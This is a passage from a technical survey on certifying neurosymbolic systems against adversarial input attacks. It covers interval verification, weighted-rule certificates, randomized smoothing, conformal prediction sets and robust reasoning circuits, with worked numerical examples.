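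The relaxed method saved a lot of time and gave up little in return. It completed every experiment on a single processor thread. The optimiser could use up to 1,024 threads, but with a budget of 0.01 it failed to verify any sum of five or six digits in 72 hours. The researchers also tried Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks. It took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network without any addition.

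Certificates for hard and soft systems should differ more on other rules. In the earlier example of five unlikely hazards, suppose the verifier shows that each probability stays between 0.10 and 0.14. All five labels must then stay "absent", so the hard-label car has a certificate for driving on. The soft car has no such certificate, because the probability of at least one hazard could reach 0.53.

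The opposite happens when a system acts if at least two of three detectors fire. Suppose two detectors have probabilities between 0.46 and 0.56, and the third is between 0 and 0.10. The first two labels could change, which could change the hard-label answer. But the soft probability is at most about 0.36, so the soft system can be certified not to act.

### Certified driving frames

Manginas and colleagues also applied the relaxed method to dashcam videos from the ROAD-R dataset. One network detects red lights and cars in front, and a second network chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules given earlier require the vehicle to brake for a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. A frame counts as robust if the probability that the rules hold is guaranteed to stay above 0.5.

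| L∞ budget | Certified frames |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

Each frame took about 0.09 seconds at every budget, but the budgets are tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so changing a single pixel by one level exceeds every budget in the table. The largest budget is a thirtieth of the 0.03 that Richards and colleagues used in most of their attacks.

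The 0% in the last row means that the method couldn't prove any frame robust at that budget, not that an attacker could succeed on every frame. As in the driving rule above, interval arithmetic ignores how quantities move together, so the ranges it gives are too wide, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. For instance, if x is between 0 and 1, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0. The share of certified frames is therefore a lower limit on the share that are robust. A strong attack would give an upper limit, since any frame on which it succeeds is not robust.

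Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the networks, because the rules compile to a very small circuit. Computing exact bounds for that circuit gave nearly identical results. Certifying hard labels with the same interval method would probably have the same problem, since it would start from the same network bounds. Manginas and colleagues suggest using tighter bounds inside the network and training networks to be easier to verify.

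The certified property is also weaker than safe driving, because it requires only that the chosen action be consistent with the detected objects. The rules hold if the detector confidently misses a red light and the car accelerates. They also hold if the car brakes on an empty road, so a network that always braked would be certified on every frame.

### Certificates for rules with weights

The certificates described so far take the rules as fixed. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ask whether adding rules to a network makes more of its answers certifiable. They study Markov logic networks, in which each rule has a weight, and breaking a rule makes a combination of concepts less likely but not impossible. The relative probability of a combination is the product of the network's concept probabilities, multiplied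 by e^w for each rule of weight w that the combination satisfies.

Here is a simplified version of their road-sign example, with an invented weight. Suppose an attack could lower the stop-sign detector's probability to 0.3, but could not lower the probability that the word "STOP" is present below 0.9. The rule "anything with the word STOP on it is a stop sign" has a weight of 3, and e³ is about 20.1. In the worst case, the relative probabilities are:

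- stop sign, with or without the word: 0.3 × 20.1 = 6.03
- neither a stop sign nor the word: 0.7 × 0.1 × 20.1 = 1.41
- the word but no stop sign, which breaks the rule: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

The probability of a stop sign is 6.03 / 8.07, or about 0.75. The stop-sign detector alone had no certificate, but the combined system has one. To defeat it, an attacker would have to fool both detectors in a consistent way. The rule could also turn a false reading of the word into a false stop sign, so a certificate has to allow for changes in every detector at once.

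Yang and colleagues prove that certifying such a reasoner is #P-hard in general. A fast robustness checker could be used to compute the answer's probability quickly, and computing that probability is already known to be #P-hard. Their proof adds an adjustable bonus β to the weight of every combination in which the answer is "yes". As β rises, the probability of "yes" follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest where the probability is 0.5. Running the checker at many values of β locates this steepest point. For example, a bonus of β = 1.1 triples the odds of "yes". If the curve is steepest there, tripling the odds made them even, so the original odds were one to three.

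Yang and colleagues then give a method for rules small enough to compute probabilities exactly. The answer's probability is the total weight of the "yes" combinations divided by the total weight of all combinations. Bounding the two totals separately is easier, but the result is loose because each bound may be based on a different attack. They therefore add a term to the logarithm of each total. The two terms cancel if both bounds are based on the same attack, and penalise some of the cases where the attacks differ. Any coefficients for these terms give a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

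The intervals for the detectors come from randomized smoothing, which averages a detector's output over many copies of the image with random noise added. This average can change only slowly. If it is g for the original image, then after an attack of straight-line length C it stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With g = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.25, the range is 0.78 to 0.96. Because the researchers estimate the average from a finite number of noisy copies, their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence instead of absolute certainty.

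They tested the method on 12 types of German road sign. The reasoner used 13 extra detectors for attributes such as an octagonal border, with rules linking signs to attributes and ruling out incompatible attributes. The table gives the share of test images for which they certified the correct answer, using the best noise level for each method and attack size:

| Attack size (straight-line distance) | Network alone | With detectors and rules |
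|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The gain falls from 5.2 points to 0.8 as the attack grows. Part of the gain may come from the attribute labels that the extra detectors learned from, which the standalone network never received.

A second test used news articles about nine companies' shares. Networks extracted prices and percentage changes, and the rules required these to agree from one day to the next. When each network's probability could move by up to 0.5, the rules raised the certified share from 94.7% to 100%. With a limit of 0.9, the rules raised it from 38.4% to 58.8%. But Yang and colleagues assumed these limits because they had no good way to certify networks that read text. The results therefore certify only the reasoner and don't show how much an attacker would have to change an article.

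The first version of the paper, *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020), reports certifying more than 50% of answers on images of primates even when half of the detectors are under attack. The assumption that only half are attacked suits detectors with separate cameras. If all the detectors read the same image, an attacker who alters it can affect all of them.

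### Certifying the whole system with noise

Randomized smoothing can also treat the network and the reasoner as a single unit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, add noise to the image 10,000 times, run the whole system on each copy and take the most common final answer. That answer is certain to stay the same for any attack shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the share of noisy copies that give the most common answer and p_B is the share that give the runner-up. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.977 and p_B = 0.023, the safe distance is 2. As before, sampling makes the guarantee statistical, with 99.9% confidence.

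This calculation uses only the final answers, so it works whether the network passes hard labels or probabilities to the reasoner. Researchers could use it to certify both versions of the same system and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues tested only a reasoner that receives probabilities.

Their largest test asked the system to name 50 kinds of animal, using 1,590 rules such as "a raccoon is furry". At a distance of 2, they certified 61.8% of the images, compared with 36.0% for the best method without rules. A network trained on the same attributes but without a reasoner reached only 34.0%, so the extra labels alone don't explain the gain. Results on other data varied widely:

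| Task | Permitted attack | Best method without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one of 50 known words | distance 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 7 changed features | 22.6% | 54.5% |
| Recognising road signs | distance 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |

The rules help most with words, perhaps because knowing the 50 permitted words lets clear letters correct doubtful ones.

To handle so many rules, Zhang and colleagues replaced exact reasoning with a second neural network that approximates it. They trained this network partly on the correct answers, so some of the gain may come from ordinary learning instead of the rules. The certificates are valid for the tested system, but they guarantee only that its answer is stable, so the approximate reasoner can break a rule and still be certified.

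These distances are not directly comparable with the L∞ budgets used elsewhere. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 brightness values, so an attack of length 2 spread evenly over all of them changes each by 0.005. An attack that changes every value by 0.03 has a length of nearly 12. Even the 61.8% result therefore does not cover the full range of attacks that Richards and colleagues allowed on photographs.

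## What can be passed instead of one label or a full distribution?

Some systems pass the reasoner a short list of plausible labels, or a set of labels that contains the right one at a known rate. Scallop also narrows the possibilities by keeping only the most probable proofs, but it does so during the reasoning instead of before it. Other systems keep all the probabilities but add them up over groups of similar concept combinations.

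### Letting a solver choose from a list

*A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers questions about CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The objects come in two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes, which makes 96 classes. A network finds the objects and scores every class for each one. A logic solver then answers questions such as "What shape is the red object?"

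For each object, the system passes on every class whose score reaches a threshold:

θ = mean − α × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation describe the network's top scores on a separate set of pictures, and the designer chooses α. With a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.2 and α = 2, the threshold is 0.4. A well-trained network's top scores vary less, which raises the threshold and shortens the lists. If no class reaches the threshold, the system passes the k highest-scoring classes (k = 1 in the experiments).

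The solver must choose exactly one class from each list. A class with score s carries a penalty of −1000 × ln(s), up to a maximum of 5,000, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 105 and a score of 0.3 gives 1,204. The solver looks for the set of choices with the lowest total penalty that gives the question an answer. Suppose the question asks for the shape of the red object, and the picture contains one red cylinder, but the network gives "blue" a higher score than "red". The question has no answer if no object is labelled red, so the solver chooses "red" and answers "cylinder".

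The table gives results for 15,000 questions. An epoch is one pass through the training pictures.

| Training | Passed to the solver | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 epochs | top class | 64.4% | 17.6% | 18.0% | 84 s |
| 25 epochs | list, α = 2 | 84.1% | 13.5% | 2.4% | 154 s |
| 200 epochs | top class | 97.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 87 s |
| 200 epochs | list, α = 2 | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 130 s |

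The lists helped the poorly trained network a great deal, mostly by leaving fewer questions unanswered, but made almost no difference to the well-trained one. NeurASP, a related system that lets the solver consider all 96 classes, answered 86.1% of the questions correctly with the poorly trained network. This was two points better than the lists, but it took 9,149 seconds, about 60 times as long.

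CLEVR questions always have an answer, and the solver relies on this. If someone asks about a red object in a picture that has none, the solver will treat a blue object as red whenever "red" is on that object's list of possible labels. An attacker who writes the question could exploit this without changing the picture.

### At the edge of the list

A list changes abruptly when a score crosses the threshold, much as a hard label does at a tie. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.30 and the picture shows a red cylinder and a purple cube. The network is uncertain only about the colours. It scores the cylinder 0.40 for blue and 0.31 for red, and the cube 0.69 for purple and 0.29 for red. "Red" is on the cylinder's list but not the cube's, so the solver answers "cylinder".

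An attacker now lowers the cylinder's score for red by 0.02, to 0.29, and raises the cube's by 0.02, to 0.31. Only the cube can now be red, so the answer becomes "cube". A solver with all the scores would still answer "cylinder", because 0.29 × 0.69 = 0.20 is more than 0.40 × 0.31 = 0.12. A system that passed only the top classes would have found no red object before or after the attack. Of the three interfaces, only the list produces a wrong answer here because of these changes.

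The attack works because it removes the right colour from the cylinder's list. If the attacker had only raised the cube's score, the solver could have chosen either object as the red one and would have kept "cylinder", which has the lower penalty. Only lowering the cylinder's score would have left the solver with no answer. Adding a wrong candidate is therefore harmless as long as the right one is still available and has a lower penalty.

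Adding many wrong candidates could still slow the system down. When Eiter and colleagues raised α from 2 to 2.5 for the poorly trained network, the total time rose from 154 to 3,656 seconds because more classes passed the threshold. They did not test attacks, but an image altered to give many classes a middling score might have a similar effect. If the scores were probabilities that add up to 1, at most 1/θ classes could reach a threshold of θ, so at most ten could reach a threshold of 0.1. The scores in this system can add up to more than 1, so a designer would need a separate limit on the number of candidates.

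The attacker can also push every class's probability below the threshold. With k = 1, the solver then receives only the top class, as it would from a hard-label system, even though the network's output for that object is especially uncertain.

### Sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction chooses the threshold so that engineers know how often the right class will be on the list, which they can't know from Eiter and colleagues' threshold. They first collect calibration images, which have known labels and weren't used in training. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right class, so a high score means that the network did badly.

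Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the engineers want sets that contain the right class 90% of the time. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because the position for n images is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two.

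The method works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the right class in the set. The network's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but a poor network will produce large sets. Coverage, the share of images whose set contains the right class, is guaranteed only on average over all images, so it can be higher than 90% on easy images and lower on hard ones.

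With several concepts, the chances of a miss can add up. If two digits must both be in their sets 90% of the time, each set needs 95% coverage. With ten concepts, each needs 99%, which makes the sets larger.

The program then has to work with sets. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024) run each step of a program on sets of possible values. If the first digit is in {3, 5} and the second is in {6, 8}, the sum is in {9, 11, 13}. The result contains the true sum whenever both sets contain the true digits. Unlike a soft reasoner, though, the program has no probabilities for ranking the three sums.

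### Pruning the sets with rules

Rules can make the sets smaller. In *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) remove every combination of labels that breaks a rule. They point out that the guarantee still holds if the true labels always obey the rule. In the example of the clerk who recorded a sum of 13, the sets {3, 8} and {5, 6} allow four pairs, and the rule leaves only 8 and 5.

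*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that builds separate sets for the concepts and the answers and uses each to prune the other. Suppose the digit sets are again {3, 5} and {6, 8}, and the answer set is {11, 13, 14}. The method removes 14 because no pair adds up to it, and removes the pair 3 and 6 because their sum, 9, is not in the answer set. That leaves three pairs and two sums. The researchers prove that one round of pruning is always enough.

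If the rules correctly link the true concepts to the true answer, pruning can remove the truth only when one of the two original sets missed it. So if each kind of set misses the truth at most 10% of the time, the pruned sets still contain it at least 80% of the time.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on DeepProbLog. In one task the system counts the symptoms visible in a chest X-ray, and in another it adds digits from a dataset designed to cause reasoning shortcuts. The table gives the average number of concept combinations passed on and how often they include the true one.

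| Task | Single best combination | Conformal set | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | right 47% of the time | 5.3 combinations, 91% | 2.9 combinations, 83% |
| Digits with a shortcut | right 13% of the time | 100 combinations, 100% | 12.1 combinations, 90% |

In the second task, the original set contained every possible pair of digits, a warning that the network hadn't learned to read digits. Pruning hides this warning, since the set shrinks only because the answer set rules out most of the sums. Engineers who want to detect shortcuts should therefore look at the sets before pruning. They also need some calibration images with known digits, which training on sums alone doesn't require.

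### Why an attack breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker breaks that assumption by changing the image so that the right class gets an unusually bad score. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that coverage fell drastically even when the changes were imperceptible.

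In the example above, the right class drops out of the set when its probability falls from 0.16 to 0.14. Classes close to the cutoff are the easiest to remove. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. When peers pressed a model towards a different answer, coverage fell most for questions where the right answer had started just above the cutoff.

One missing digit is enough to remove the true pair. If the attacker removes the 5 from {3, 5} and the true digits are 5 and 6, the program returns {9, 11}, which still includes the right sum because 3 and 8 also make 11. If the true digits are 5 and 8, the right sum, 13, is lost. An attack that removes the right sum from the answer set also removes the true pair from the concept set, because pruning discards pairs that no longer lead to a permitted answer.

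An attacker may prefer to make the sets larger, since a car whose answer set is {stop, go} still needs some other way to decide. Bortolotti and colleagues offer a version that limits set size. On the X-rays, sets limited to two answers and five combinations contained the right answer 91% of the time and the right combination 89% of the time. A limit like this would stop an attacker from overloading the reasoner with candidates, but the attacker could instead try to exclude the right candidate by raising the scores of wrong ones. Their main experiments cover incomplete rules but not attacks.

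### Sets that allow for an attack

Robust versions of these sets include every class that could have been in the set before an attack. Suppose the ordinary cutoff is a probability of 0.15 and no permitted attack can change a probability by more than 0.10. The robust cutoff is then 0.05, so the set for probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 contains all three classes. If the right class is in the ordinary set for the unaltered image, it is also in the robust set for the altered one, so the 90% guarantee holds again.

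These sets can be very large. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how far an attack can move the scores. For photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the sets contained an average of 111 classes, while an earlier method based on random noise included all 1,000. The attack size was a straight-line distance of only 0.02, which changes each brightness value by about 0.00005 when spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

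A reasoner that received two such sets would have to consider more than 12,000 pairs. Networks that recognise a few simple concepts should produce much smaller sets, but each added concept still multiplies the number of combinations.

Massena and colleagues also show how to keep the ordinary small sets and calculate how far an attack could reduce their coverage. They found a mistake in an earlier guarantee of this kind, and avoid it by using a second group of images that were not used to set the cutoff.

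Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by adding random noise to each image once, instead of the 70 to 110 times a comparable method needs. They set a higher target on unattacked images to allow for the attack. With noise of strength 0.5 and an attack of length 0.25, a target of about 96% guarantees 90% under attack. The guarantee holds on average over the random noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can break the guarantee, so the system must draw new noise the attacker can't predict.

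Another option is to calibrate on attacked images. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) found that calibrating with a suitable attack can keep coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths at test time. The designer has to guess that range in advance.

Rules can help here too. In *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), a reasoner first uses rules to correct the network's probabilities, and the system then builds a conformal set from the corrected ones. The sets are therefore the reasoner's output and not its input. In the paper's example, an attack makes a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign with probability 0.9, but a separate detector gives "octagon" a probability of 0. The rule "stop signs are octagons" has a weight w, and the corrected probability of a stop sign is

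0.9 / (0.1 × e^w + 0.9)

With w = 1.5, the weight used in the experiments, this is 0.67. The rule weakens the false reading, but overturning it would take a weight above 2.2. In tests on road signs, small photographs and animals, an attack of length 0.25 pushed the coverage of ordinary conformal sets below the 90% target, while Kang and colleagues' sets stayed above it. The attack on their system was designed to target all of it, including its rules.

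### Adding up neighbouring combinations

The robust circuit is the modified reasoner from Chen and Zhao's experiment, which groups each valid concept combination with its neighbours. The Hamming distance between two concept combinations is the number of concepts in which they differ. For example, "red, circle, slash" and "blue, circle, slash" are at distance 1. If d is the smallest distance between valid combinations of different classes, the radius is

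r = floor((d − 1) / 2)

where "floor" means rounding down. A combination within r of one class's valid combinations can't also be within r of another's. The satellite codes described earlier use the same principle to correct errors.

Suppose a system recognizes two signs. A no-entry sign is "red, circle, slash", and an invented direction sign is "blue, square, arrow". They differ in all three concepts, so d = 3 and r = 1. The network receives an image of a no-entry sign and gives each correct concept a probability of 0.9. An attacker then lowers "red" to 0.2, which raises "blue" to 0.8. Most of the probability moves to "blue, circle, slash", at 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, while the true combination keeps 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162.

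No real sign looks like "blue, circle, slash", so the ordinary circuit has no good basis for assigning it to a class. If it favours the direction sign, the answer may be wrong. The robust circuit adds up the probabilities of all the combinations within distance 1 of each sign:

| Combination near "no entry" | Probability | Combination near "direction" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, circle, slash | 0.162 | blue, square, arrow | 0.008 |
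| blue, circle, slash | 0.648 | red, square, arrow | 0.002 |
| red, square, slash | 0.018 | blue, circle, arrow | 0.072 |
| red, circle, arrow | 0.018 | blue, square, slash | 0.072 |
| Total | 0.846 | Total | 0.154 |

The no-entry sign wins easily, and would still have 0.81 if the attacker lowered "red" to 0. With these two signs, the calculation is a soft version of a two-out-of-three vote, so an attacker who controls two concepts can defeat it.

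In general, the circuit gives each answer y the score

score(y) = the sum, over all classes c, of P(the concepts are near c | x) × the sum, over c's valid combinations a, of P(y | a)

and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. If an attack only moves probability between combinations near the same class, the scores stay the same.

Chen and Zhao also prove a limit on how far the answer's probabilities can move, measured by total variation distance, but it is often too loose to help. The limit uses the largest relative change in any group's total. Before the attack above, the totals were 0.972 and 0.028. The attack raised the second total to 5.5 times its old value, which gives a limit of 4.5, although total variation distance can never exceed 1. The actual change was 0.126. Their theoretical comparison with the ordinary circuit compares only upper limits of this kind, so the experiments are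 better evidence that the robust circuit works.

### Tests against concept bottleneck models

The experiments compared the robust circuit with three other models: the ordinary circuit, a standard concept bottleneck model, and a model that learns logical rules over its concepts. All four were at least 98.5% accurate without an attack. The attacks were designed to make the network predict chosen concepts incorrectly.

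In the five-digit test described earlier, where the attacker targeted one digit, both concept models fell below 40% accuracy, like the ordinary circuit, while the robust circuit stayed above 80%. When the attacker targeted two digits, the robust circuit was 37 points ahead of the best alternative. On sums of three digits, it was up to 45 points ahead with one digit attacked. The radius allows for two errors with five digits and one with three. When the attacker targeted more digits than that, the robust circuit's advantage tended to shrink.

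Both circuits also resisted attacks better than the concept models on synthetic faces with eight attributes, but there the robust circuit was no better than the ordinary one. Some of the circuits' lead may come from the networks that feed them. The circuits used a separate small network for each concept, while the standard concept model used one network for all of them, where an attack on one concept could more easily disturb the others.

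The attacker in these tests targeted the concepts rather than the robust circuit's final answer. An attacker who knew how the circuit groups combinations could look for the easiest way to move probability from one group to another, perhaps by slightly lowering the network's confidence in several digits instead of changing its prediction for one. The results therefore don't show how well the design would withstand the strongest attack.

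Chen and Zhao also varied the radius on the five-digit task. Any radius other than 2 made the system less robust. At a radius of 5, every combination counts as near every class, so the image no longer affects the answer, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

### When classes are too close together

The robust circuit can tolerate errors only when valid combinations are far apart, and the researchers built their datasets that way. Both digit datasets allow only ten combinations, out of 1,000 possible for three digits and 100,000 for five. In ordinary addition, every combination is valid and changing one digit changes the sum. The smallest distance between valid combinations is then 1 and the radius is 0, so the circuit cannot tolerate even one wrong digit.

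The full German dataset of real road signs also has a radius of 0, because some signs differ in only one attribute. To get a radius of 1, Chen and Zhao kept only some of the signs and merged them into four classes. One class contains all eight speed limits from 20 to 120, so the system can recognise a speed-limit sign but can't identify the limit.

Listing an attribute twice increases the distance d but adds little protection, because an attack that fools the network about that attribute will normally make both copies wrong. Adding a different attribute would help more, especially if a separate sensor measured it.

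An attack on one attribute also damages the others, which could cause more errors than the radius allows, even on the merged signs. Chen and Zhao think the network had learned to use one attribute as evidence for another. For example, diamond-shaped signs in this dataset are always white, so the network may judge colour partly from shape. As the attacks grew stronger, both circuits lost their lead over the concept models on the merged signs.

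Training on attacked images made attacks on one attribute do much less damage to the others. For each training example, the researchers attacked a randomly chosen attribute and trained the network to give the right values anyway. Both circuits then outperformed the concept models at every attack strength tested, but the concept models did not receive the same extra training, so this comparison favours the circuits.
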